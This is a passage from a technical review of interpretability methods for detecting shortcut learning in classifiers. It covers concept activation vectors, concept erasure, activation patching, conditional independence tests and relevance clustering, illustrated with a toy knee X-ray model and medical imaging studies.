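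The most direct fix is to choose better examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking them all from one class. In the toy case, comparing tagged and untagged healthy knees gives exactly (0, 1), which removes the false alarm. The method needs some tagged healthy knees, and it does not help with features, such as age, that vary with the tag within a class.

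Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the random images with examples of related features, for instance by fitting "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed", so that the result concerns stripes relative to those textures. A poor choice of comparison images can also make the concept classifiers less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues studied a melanoma classifier and fitted concept classifiers for the signs that dermatologists use. These were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison images were random, and 60–75% accurate when experts had labelled the comparison images as lacking the sign.

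However, the directions for regular and irregular blood vessels then resembled each other more than they resembled the direction for any other sign, although they should be opposites. This is probably because both pointed away from the same images without visible vessels. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that they could not interpret these TCAV scores, even though the scores mostly agreed across layers and irregular signs raised the score for malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect.

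Comparing the angles between directions revealed this problem but did not fix it. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the directions of correlated features towards right angles, but right angles alone do not guarantee the correct answer. In the toy case, the same skewed examples give (0.8, 0.6) for joint narrowing. An analyst who kept that direction and rotated the tag's direction to be perpendicular to it would get (−0.6, 0.8) for the tag. B's derivative would then be −1.2, which is still a false alarm but with the opposite sign.

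Rane and colleagues replace separate directions with a joint analysis called ICON. It works on all labelled features and the diagnosis together:

1. Find the combination of features and the combination of latent coordinates that vary together most strongly.
2. Remove what this pair explains and repeat with the remainder.
3. Divide the variance that each pair explains among the features, giving any overlap to the feature with the largest weight.
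4. Report the rest of the variance as unexplained.

In the last two layers of the classifier trained without the microscope artifact, the artifact accounted for less than 1% of the variance that ICON attributed to the listed features and classes. Across ten models trained with the artifact in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, the artifact's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. In simulated images where the true importance of each feature was known, ICON's error just before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods.

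ICON also suggested that a model for detecting binge drinking from brain scans relied mainly on sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the model on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to chance.

The rule for dividing overlap is a convention chosen to reduce false alarms, but it can also hide a shortcut. If a tag is closely correlated with the diagnosis, ICON may attribute to the diagnosis variance that comes from the tag. Except at the output, ICON measures how strongly a feature shapes the representation, but not how the readout uses it.

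### Directions that the fitting method distorts

Fitting can also tilt v even when the feature correlates with nothing else. In the earlier brightness example, the best classifier pointed along (1, −1), although adding a tag moves z along (1, 0). Suppose a readout returns the second coordinate, which is the brightness. Its derivative along (1, 0) is 0, so adding a tag does not change the score. Along the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, the derivative is −0.71, and an analyst using that direction would wrongly conclude that the tag lowers the score.

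Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend using the difference between the mean representations of inputs with and without the feature as the concept direction. This method predicts z from the label. A classifier does the reverse, so it also uses any coordinate that helps to cancel noise. The original TCAV software fits a classifier by default, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*.

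To compare the two methods, Pahde and colleagues used pairs of images with and without a feature and measured how z changed between them. On three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the direction of this change than the classifiers' directions were, at all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16. The classifiers were better at separating images with the feature from images without it, so they remain the better choice for detecting a feature.

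Another test used generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part, with the other parts random. A network has to use that part to recognize the class, so the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Directions computed as a difference of means gave perfect results on all three networks tested, while directions taken from classifiers did so on only one. The difference of means therefore missed fewer features, but this test cannot show whether it also gives fewer false alarms, because the networks needed every part tested.

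The difference of means also makes entanglement worse. It produced the misleading (0.6, 0.8) in the toy case, where a classifier could have used z2 alone and found (0, 1). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* makes the same point about correlated labels and therefore recommends examples from one class. So the difference of means is a good choice only when the analyst has balanced the examples for features that might interfere.

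### Results that change with the layer

An analyst can run TCAV at any layer, but the results may differ between layers. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at one layer alters a later layer. By the chain rule, the derivative along v at the earlier layer equals the derivative along Jv at the later one. But the analyst fits a new direction at the later layer, and it need not point along Jv. J also varies between inputs because the network is nonlinear.

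Nicolson and colleagues proved that a fixed direction in one layer can have the same effect as a fixed direction in another layer for every input only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a periodic part. Ordinary networks don't meet this condition. In their network for coloured shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers at both layers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy.

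The agreement score ranges from 0, where the layers split evenly, to 1, where all are on the same side of the random baseline. It averaged 0.84 for this network and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The score was 0.5 or lower in 23% of cases for this network and 14% for the ResNet-50, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the others. An analyst who tests one layer may happen to pick one that disagrees with most of the others, and an analyst who tests several could report only the most convenient result.

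Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. *GCAV* (2025) instead builds one global direction from all of them, which made the scores much steadier on GoogleNet, a standard image classifier. *E-TCAV* (2026) reduces computation by using the layer just before the output in place of the others. The derivative at that layer is usually the same for every input, so one dot product is enough to compute the sensitivity, as in the toy case.

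Nicolson and colleagues also avoid that layer, because the TCAV score of any one direction there can only be 0% or 100%. An analyst could instead report the derivative itself, which is still informative. A result can be wrong even when the layers agree, because the same false alarm can appear at every layer if the tag occurs with arthritis in the examples.

### Dependence on position

A convolutional layer computes a set of numbers for each position in a grid laid over the image. The direction v therefore has separate weights for each position, and it may represent the feature only where the examples showed it. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes on one side of the image, the weights were close to zero on the other side, so a step along that direction barely tests for stripes there.

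They suggest plotting the size of the weights at each position. In their melanoma classifier, the weights of the direction for dark borders were concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifiers for possible shortcuts more accurate. TCAV then found significant effects at more layers, although the results for a ruler in the picture still contradicted each other.

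Separate concept directions for different positions can be useful. In a network that recognised striped triangles on the left, the directions for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often scored no better than random directions.

The pneumonia model that responded to a metal token had learned a shortcut based on where each hospital put the token. An analyst who pooled examples from all hospitals would get a direction for "token present", and a step along it might not change a score that depends on the token's position. Testing a separate direction for each hospital's token would be better.

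### Counting signs and ignoring size

The TCAV score uses only the sign of the derivative, not its size. Adding a tag raises readout A's output by 3 and raises the output of a readout that computes 2z1 + 0.01z2 − 1 by only 0.01, but both readouts score 100% for the tag. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this and said that another measure could include the size.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting signs also makes the score unstable. The variance of the concept direction falls in proportion to 1/N for N examples. But for a feature with no influence, the derivative settles close to zero, and its sign stays random however many examples the analyst collects. Averaging over refits helps, but splitting a fixed number of examples among them makes each direction noisier.

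Schnoor and colleagues use all the examples for one direction and replace each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S(x) / τ(x)).

Here τ(x) is the standard error of the derivative, caused by the limited number of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Under the paper's assumptions, the result is the probability that the true derivative is positive. A derivative half a standard error above zero counts as 0.69, and a derivative two standard errors above zero counts as 0.98.

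The new score measures confidence in the sign of the sensitivity, so it still does not show how large the sensitivity is. With enough examples, τ(x) becomes so small that even the readout with a weight of 0.01 scores close to 1. If the feature has no influence, the new score for a single input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It therefore varies less than a score that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, but it does not settle at 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues also offer a flatter curve, which keeps these scores closer to 0.5.

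*A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), which tests models that predict where species live, describes Robust TCAV, a variant that applies a threshold of 0.05 to the derivative. But the derivative depends on the scale of the layer. Multiplying every coordinate of z by 10 and dividing the readout's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged but cuts the derivative along v to a tenth. Multiplying the derivative by the distance that the feature typically moves z removes this dependence. For readout A, the tag moves z by 1 and the derivative is 3, so the effect is 3. After rescaling, the tag moves z by 10 and the derivative is 0.3, so the effect is still 3.

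### Why local sensitivity falls short of reliance

A clearly nonzero derivative shows that a small step along v would change the class score at the inputs tested. A probe cannot provide this evidence because it does not involve the readout. But whether the network relies on a feature depends on what happens when the feature itself changes. A tag is either on the X-ray or not, so the effect of a small step may not match the effect of adding or removing the tag.

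If the readout is a weighted sum and v is correct, the derivative multiplied by the distance gives the exact effect of adding a tag. With a curved readout it may not. Consider two more readouts for the toy case:

- Readout C computes 2z1 + 6 max(0, z2 − 0.5) − 1.5.
- Readout D computes 2z1 + 4z2(1 − z2) − 1.

Since z1 and z2 are always 0 or 1, C gives exactly the same scores as A for every patient, and D the same scores as B. Their derivatives along the correct direction (0, 1) are very different:

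| Readout | Effect of adding a tag | Derivative, no tag | Derivative, tag present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 4 | −4 |

On untagged X-rays, TCAV would not detect C's reliance on the tag and would indicate that D is sensitive to it. The derivative measures how the output changes when z2 moves slightly above or below 0 or 1, but no X-ray in this example has those values.

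Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested directions for 50 concepts in four language models. They measured how much a step along each direction raised the probability of words that express the concept. The effect depended heavily on the surrounding text. It was 84% smaller where the model's output was insensitive to the direction, and 95% smaller where the text left little room for the concept's words to become more likely. In some contexts, the step made those words less likely. A single score for a whole class can hide such reversals.

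The derivative also does not show whether the diagnosis changes. The readout 2z1 + 0.5z2 − 1 has a positive derivative for the tag in every patient, but adding or removing the tag never changes the diagnosis. To check a contract about the diagnosis, the analyst has to make the full change to the concept and compare the outputs.

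## Whether the output depends on a feature: removal, replacement and conditional tests

An analyst can change a feature completely by deleting it from the latent representation, or by giving it the value it has for another patient. The two edits can give different answers, because "the model uses the tag" can mean at least four things. Readout A, which computes 2z1 + 3z2 − 1.5, shows how they come apart:

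- The output is *sensitive* to the tag if it relies on the tag, as A's does: adding a tag raises the score by 3.
- The output *needs* the tag if the model cannot reach the same answers without it. In the collected data, which contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), A does not need the tag. Setting z2 to 0 lowers its score for the arthritic knee from 3.5 to 0.5, but the diagnosis stays the same.
- The tag *alone can produce* the output if it is enough without the other features. With z1 fixed at 0, the tag still moves A's score from −1.5 to 1.5, so it is enough for A.
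- The tag's effect *passes through* a part of the representation if that part carries the effect to the output when the network runs normally. In A, z2 carries it.

If a contract forbids the tag to change a diagnosis, the relevant test is whether the diagnosis changes when the tag is fully changed. An analyst who checked only whether accuracy falls without the tag would be testing whether A needs the tag. A would pass that test on the collected data, because joint narrowing can substitute for the tag there.

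### Deleting one direction

If v is a concept direction of length 1, the dot product z · v measures how far z extends along it. The formula

z' = z − (z · v)v

removes that component, so z' · v = 0. The analyst passes z' to the unchanged readout and compares the new output with the old one. For the toy case, with readout B computing 2z1 − 1, the scores are:

| z | A, original | A, (0, 1) removed | A, (0.6, 0.8) removed | B, original | B, (0, 1) removed | B, (0.6, 0.8) removed |
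|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 3.5 | 0.5 | −1.54 | 1 | 1 | −0.68 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.38 | −1 | −1 | −1.96 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.66 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |

Removing the correct direction, (0, 1), corrects A's wrong answer for the tagged healthy knee and leaves B's output unchanged. Removing the direction produced by skewed examples, (0.6, 0.8), does change B's output. For the untagged arthritic knee, z · v is 0.6, so z' is (1, 0) − 0.6(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), and B's score falls from 1 to 0.28. For the tagged arthritic knee, B's diagnosis changes, so an analyst using this direction would wrongly conclude that B used the tag.

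The result also depends on what the analyst puts in place of the feature. In the toy case, 0 means "no tag", but in a real latent space a zero component may correspond to nothing in particular, so analysts often substitute the feature's average. If 60% of patients in the toy case have a tag, substituting the average sets z2 to 0.6, and A gives every healthy knee a score of 0.3 and diagnoses arthritis.

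### Deleting everything a linear probe can find

Networks often encode a feature redundantly, so a new probe can still find it after the analyst has deleted one direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which repeats the deletion:

1. Train a linear probe for the feature.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every latent representation, using the formula above.
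3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" applied INLP to word vectors that carried gender associations. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A readout with hidden layers may therefore still use a feature that INLP was meant to remove.

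Repeated deletion also damages the representations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that every projection shortens the vectors, eventually to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared INLP's 35 rounds with a single projection based on the difference between the group means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less.

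*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss (the kind normally used to train linear probes), exactly when all groups have the same mean representation. The LEACE method makes the smallest edit that achieves this, measured by the average squared change:

1. Subtract the overall mean from z.
2. Rescale the result so that the data vary equally in every direction.
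3. Find its component in the directions that correlate with the feature.
4. Undo the rescaling and subtract that component from the original z.

### Damage to correlated features

Even this smallest edit changes features that correlate with the target. Take the skewed collection again, in which 87.5% of tagged patients and 12.5% of untagged patients have arthritis, and suppose that half of all patients have a tag. LEACE then gives

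z' = z − (z2 − 0.5)(0.75, 1).

The second coordinate becomes 0.5 for everyone, and the first averages 0.5 in both groups. But all of B's scores change by 0.75. Its score for an untagged arthritic knee rises from 1 to 1.75, and its score for a tagged one falls from 1 to 0.25. Joint narrowing predicts the tag in these data, so no method can make the tag unpredictable and leave joint narrowing intact.

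The edit also makes z1 depend on the tag, which it did not before. Before the edit, z1 was 1 for every arthritic knee. Afterwards it is 0.625 with a tag and 1.375 without, so a probe restricted to arthritic patients can recover the tag perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that information hidden in a whole dataset may remain visible within one class. To address this, they trained each round's probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen class.

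*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each task label. It adds that a linear score can still separate the groups, as measured by AUC, even when their means are equal. In the toy case, the edited first coordinate still predicts the tag with an AUC of 0.77 across all patients. The paper also discusses SPLINCE, which equalises the group means while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label.

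The simplest protection is to fit the eraser on examples in which the tag and the disease vary independently. LEACE then changes only z2 and leaves B's scores unchanged.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer's 768-coordinate representations and passed the result to the layer that predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the first experiment, the word was visible in the input, so BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before anything was removed.

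| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe detected the start of a phrase far better than the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt performance. BERT's last layer therefore encodes the property, but the task does not require it there. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer, which their edit did not change. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removal lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while the random control lowered it to 57.5%.

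The evidence is strongest for parts of speech, where targeted removal lowered accuracy by about 32 points and random removal by about 4. The evidence is weak for grammatical dependency, because INLP deleted nearly the whole representation and random deletion did almost as much damage.

A second control tests whether removing a property also removes information correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the true labels of the deleted property and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical dependency, so removing dependency information had destroyed other information too. Even a full recovery would not prove that only the property was removed because, as they acknowledge, the retrained layer may use the labels to make up for unrelated damage.

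### Copying a feature from another input

Replacement spares the analyst from deciding what an absent feature looks like. In *activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, the analyst:

1. runs the network on a source input and stores its latent representation;
2. runs the network on a second input, but replaces part of its representation with the stored values;
3. checks whether the output changes as it should if that part carries the feature.

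For a single direction v of length 1, the patched representation is

z' = z + (z_source · v − z · v)v.

Removal is patching with a source whose component is zero. Patching from a tagged healthy knee into an untagged one along (0, 1) moves A's score from −1.5 to 1.5 and leaves B's at −1. Patching along (0.6, 0.8) raises B's score to −0.04, just short of a diagnosis, so a bad direction misleads in patching too.

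A patch may also fail because the direction was poorly chosen. Shafran and Geva found that linear probes often pick directions that barely affect the rest of the network. When they confined the probes to directions that affect the output, the probes' median success at steering language models rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by 3%. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to search directly for a direction along which patching works. Success on the examples used in that search is weak evidence, because the direction was chosen to produce it.

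Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a demanding replacement test on a network with a 192-number internal state, trained to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They edited the state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, to imitate a change in one object's velocity, then let the network run for 12 steps without new observations.

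After a velocity edit, the predicted motion had to match a simulation with the altered velocity, and quantities the edit should not affect had to stay the same. The motion also had to differ from runs with no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target. Velocity edits met Liu and Chen's preset replication rule, which required success on two of three newly trained networks. Edits to an object's position failed the specificity controls.

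### Dormant paths

A patch can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example. The network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and then computes 2h2 + h3, so its output is always x. This output comes only from the third coordinate. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

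Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the input 5, although the patch doesn't change h3. The patch carries the difference between the inputs from the disconnected coordinate, h1, into the dormant one, h2.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". They used DAS to find directions that encode which name came first, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite order. They searched one layer's neurons and the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. To test for a dormant path, they deleted the part of each direction that the next weight matrix maps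 to zero.

| Patch | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching a single direction among the neurons had a larger effect than patching all the neurons, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal.

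Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They consider it a fact about the geometry of representations, which naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. They also show that the deletion test would wrongly reject the small network's third coordinate, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

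That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Scaling it back to length 1 gives 5 again, but so does rescaling the dormant-path direction, so in this network the test either rejects both directions or accepts both. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two directions is artificial here, because rotating the hidden coordinates swaps their roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

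The two teams also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues regard the search as a failure because only 4.2% of answers flipped, even though the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They note that the preference measure can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

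A patch that works on new examples may be enough for controlling a model, but it is not enough for verification, because the patched state may never occur in use. In the small network, h2 is 2 after the dormant-path patch but 0 for every real input, so the patch does not show that the signal normally passes through that direction. An analyst can check for this problem by also patching the whole layer. Wu and colleagues add that the direction should be fitted on many examples and tested on others. In one of their further experiments, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted and tested each direction on a single pair of facts.

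### Keeping the edited input realistic

Edits can also produce images or vectors unlike any the network has met, and its response to those may not reflect its behaviour on patients. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) tackles this with a second network that has learned what realistic images look like. The study examined a classifier that recognises Alzheimer's disease from brain scans of the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in patients with the disease. To test whether the classifier depends on hippocampal volume, the researchers did the following:

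1. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each scan into a short vector and reconstructs the scan from it.
2. They moved each scan's vector in small steps, each time in the direction that changes the volume of the reconstructed hippocampus fastest.
3. They stopped when the volume reached the average for the dataset.
4. They gave the reconstructed scans to the classifier.

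This latent space belongs to the autoencoder, so the test does not show where the classifier itself encodes volume. It does show what happens when every patient has the same volume:

| Scans given to the classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 0.82 |
| Volume held fixed | 0.53 |
| Aspect ratio held fixed | 0.80 |
| Average brightness held fixed | 0.81 |
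| Random feature held fixed | 0.82 |

Accuracy fell almost to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the classifier depends on volume or something that changes with it. Accidental changes in brightness or aspect ratio cannot explain the fall, because fixing those features directly had little effect. A local pattern of shrinkage that correlates with volume could still explain it.

When the researchers edited the pixels directly, without the autoencoder, holding the volume constant lowered accuracy only to 0.77, and the result varied more between splits of the data. Unrealistic edits can therefore make a network seem not to depend on a feature it uses, as well as seem to depend on one it doesn't use.

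Another test of the method used drawings of ellipses in two classes that differed only in aspect ratio. Fixing the aspect ratio reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, as it should. But fixing the vertical position, which is unrelated to the class, reduced it to 0.75, slightly below the 0.79 for random features, so a drop of that size is not evidence that a model uses a feature.

If a feature occupies a definite region of the image, the analyst can cover that region or suppress the matching activations. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) did both on five image datasets, including chest X-rays. Suppressing the regions they had linked to the intended task substantially reduced accuracy. Suppressing shortcut regions while amplifying task regions generally narrowed the performance gaps between groups. These edits do not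 help with a feature like age, which may show throughout the image.

### Testing for dependence without an edit

When a feature is hard to edit, an analyst can instead look for a statistical association between the feature and the output. A plain correlation is not enough to show that the output depends on the feature, because even a perfect disease classifier's output correlates with everything that correlates with the disease. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether the outputs of skin cancer classifiers were still associated with a feature among images with the same true label.

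In the skewed toy collection, this test gives the right answer for both readouts. Among arthritic knees, A's score is 3.5 with a tag and 0.5 without one, while B's score is 1 in both cases. In the original collection, the test cannot detect anything because every arthritic knee has a tag and no healthy knee does.

Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, followed the same features through training. One of their tests works by shuffling:

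1. Measure the association between the feature and the output, taking the true label into account.
2. Shuffle the feature values and the outputs separately among images with the same label, which breaks any remaining link between them.
3. Measure the association again, and repeat the shuffling 1,000 times.
4. Reject independence if fewer than 1% of the shuffled datasets show an association as strong as the real one.

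No test of this kind is reliable for every possible distribution of continuous data, so Penzel and colleagues took a majority vote of three tests. On a small artificial task with 100 input features, only two of which mattered, the vote picked out exactly those two by the end of training.

They then trained two networks to separate melanomas from harmless moles on more than 33,000 images. Both networks' outputs depended on the colour of the lesion, which dermatologists also use as a sign. They also depended on the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and on coloured patches in the picture. The network first trained on ordinary photographs relied more on irregular borders, while the one trained from scratch relied more on structures visible under a skin microscope.

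In the tests, both outputs also depended on the image's identification number, which the networks never received. The numbers are consecutive, so they indicate which collection an image came from, and the collections differ in other ways. Penzel and colleagues say that their method cannot tell whether changing a feature would change the prediction. The findings about age and sex have the same weakness, since older patients' lesions may look different.

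### Betting against independence

Adding other features to the comparison reduces this problem. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether the output is independent of one feature given all the others on a list. They measure each feature by the dot product of z with its concept direction. The test is a betting game with imaginary money, an approach that *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (2022) had already applied to conditional independence. For the tag, it goes as follows:

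1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Take one patient's output, tag value and other listed features.
3. Draw a substitute tag value at random from those that are plausible given the patient's other features.
4. Bet that the real combination can be told apart from the substitute, using a rule learned from earlier patients only.
5. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction staked and κ, between −1 and 1, is the payoff.
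6. Reject independence once the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false positives.

If the output is independent of the tag given the other features, the real and substitute values are interchangeable and the game is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. A player who reached 20 in more than 5% of games and stopped there would have an average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit applies to the chance of *ever* reaching the threshold, as *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) explains, so the analyst may check the wealth after every patient.

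The game ends sooner when the output depends strongly on the feature. If each bet raised the wealth by 20%, the wealth would pass 20 in the 17th round. Teneggi and Sulam rank features by how soon their games end. When they test several features, they raise the threshold to keep the expected share of false discoveries below α. With 20 features and α = 0.05, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200, and so on.

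In the skewed toy collection, B's output correlates with the tag, so a test that ignored the joint would raise a false alarm. Given z1, however, B's score is fixed, so no bet on the tag can make money in the long run. A's score still varies with the tag given z1, so bets against independence can win. The test gives the correct result for B only if the analyst includes joint narrowing on the list.

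Teneggi and Sulam can also test a single patient. They draw latent representations that share some of the patient's feature values, run them through the readout, and check whether also fixing the tag value changes the distribution of outputs. This test needs realistic latent representations, and the other needs plausible tag values. Teneggi and Sulam estimate both from data, which they consider practical for about 20 features. The 5% bound holds only if those estimates are right.

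The bound also does not limit how many shortcuts the test misses. In one experiment with artificial data, the conditional version never rejected independence when it used a linear measure of association. In the original toy collection, no measure would help, because the tag always matches the joint. The substitute tag is then identical to the real one, so every payoff is zero and the wealth stays at 1 for both A and B.

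## Finding features that nobody listed

Every test so far starts from a named feature, so none can find a fault that nobody has thought of. Suppose the encoder for knee X-rays has a third coordinate, z3, which is 1 if the image comes from a certain scanner, and readout E computes 2z1 + 1.5z3 − 1. An analyst who tests only joint narrowing and the tag will find nothing wrong with E, because narrowing raises the score by 2 and adding a tag never changes it. But E gives every healthy knee from that scanner a score of 0.5, and so diagnoses arthritis.

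This is a failure of coverage. E's weights add up to 3.5, and the analyst's list accounts for 2 of that, so the check covers 57% of the influence on the score. An analyst can tell from a low percentage that something is missing before knowing what it is.

Even when the listed features account for nearly all of the influence on a readout, an unlisted one can change the result. For example, a readout might add up ten listed features with a weight of 1 each and an unlisted one with a weight of 0.2, then subtract 5.1. The list covers 98% of the weight, but for a patient with five of the listed features, the unlisted one moves the score from −0.1 to 0.1 and changes the diagnosis. The percentage also depends on how the analyst divides up the influence. If a readout multiplies two features, there is no uniquely correct way to split the product between them.

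Researchers have built methods that derive candidate features from the network itself, in order to cover features that nobody listed. An analyst can then name a candidate and test it by intervention.

### Clustering relevance maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It builds on *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which divides an output score among the inputs. Starting from the output, each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

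R_i = Σ_j (c_ij / Σ_k c_kj) R_j

Here R_i is the relevance of unit i, and c_ij is its contribution to unit j in the next layer. For a tagged arthritic knee, the joint contributes 2 and the tag 3 to readout A, whose score is 3.5. Dividing the score in proportion to these contributions gives the joint a relevance of 3.5 × 2/5 = 1.4 and the tag 2.1. Removing the tag would lower the score by 3 rather than 2.1, so relevance shows an analyst where to look but doesn't measure how much the score depends on each feature.

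SpRAy applies this to a whole collection of images:

1. Compute a relevance map for each image of a class, showing how much each pixel contributed to the class score.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links similar maps into a network and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Use the gaps between successive eigenvalues of that network's matrix to judge how distinct the groups are, and show the distinct ones to a person.

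Lapuschkin and colleagues tried it on a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, which works from statistics of small image patches and is not a neural network. SpRAy found four strategies behind its label "horse":

- a horse and rider;
- a source tag, naming where the photograph came from, in upright pictures;
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding;
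- a source tag in wide pictures.

About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The tag probably produced two clusters because SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, and the tag's position differs between portrait and landscape pictures.

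The researchers had already noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, so the horse example shows only that SpRAy can recover a known fault. They found a new one in a neural network trained for the same task. This network's maps for horses highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the source tag hardly affected it. But for some pictures of aeroplanes, the network relied on the padding that the software added at the edges to make every picture square, which was often plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. People had gone through the maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used the padding.

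### From pixels to latent relevance

SpRAy in this form clusters explanations of inputs, not latent representations, which limits it to faults that appear in roughly the same place each time. Later work instead clusters the relevance that reaches the units of an inner layer. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma. The latent version kept only each channel's largest relevance in an image, which discards where in the image it occurred.

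Both versions found a cluster of pictures with the black circle of a microscope lens, but only the latent version found a cluster of pictures with rulers. Clustering the pixel maps scattered the ruler pictures among the others, since a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture.

A distinct cluster is not necessarily a fault. Pahde and colleagues point out that it may reflect a valid clinical sign that the model rarely needs, so a medical expert has to judge it. The opposite error is more worrying. If a shortcut affects nearly every image of a class, it doesn't stand out. These are the relevances for the three kinds of knee that readout A calls arthritic:

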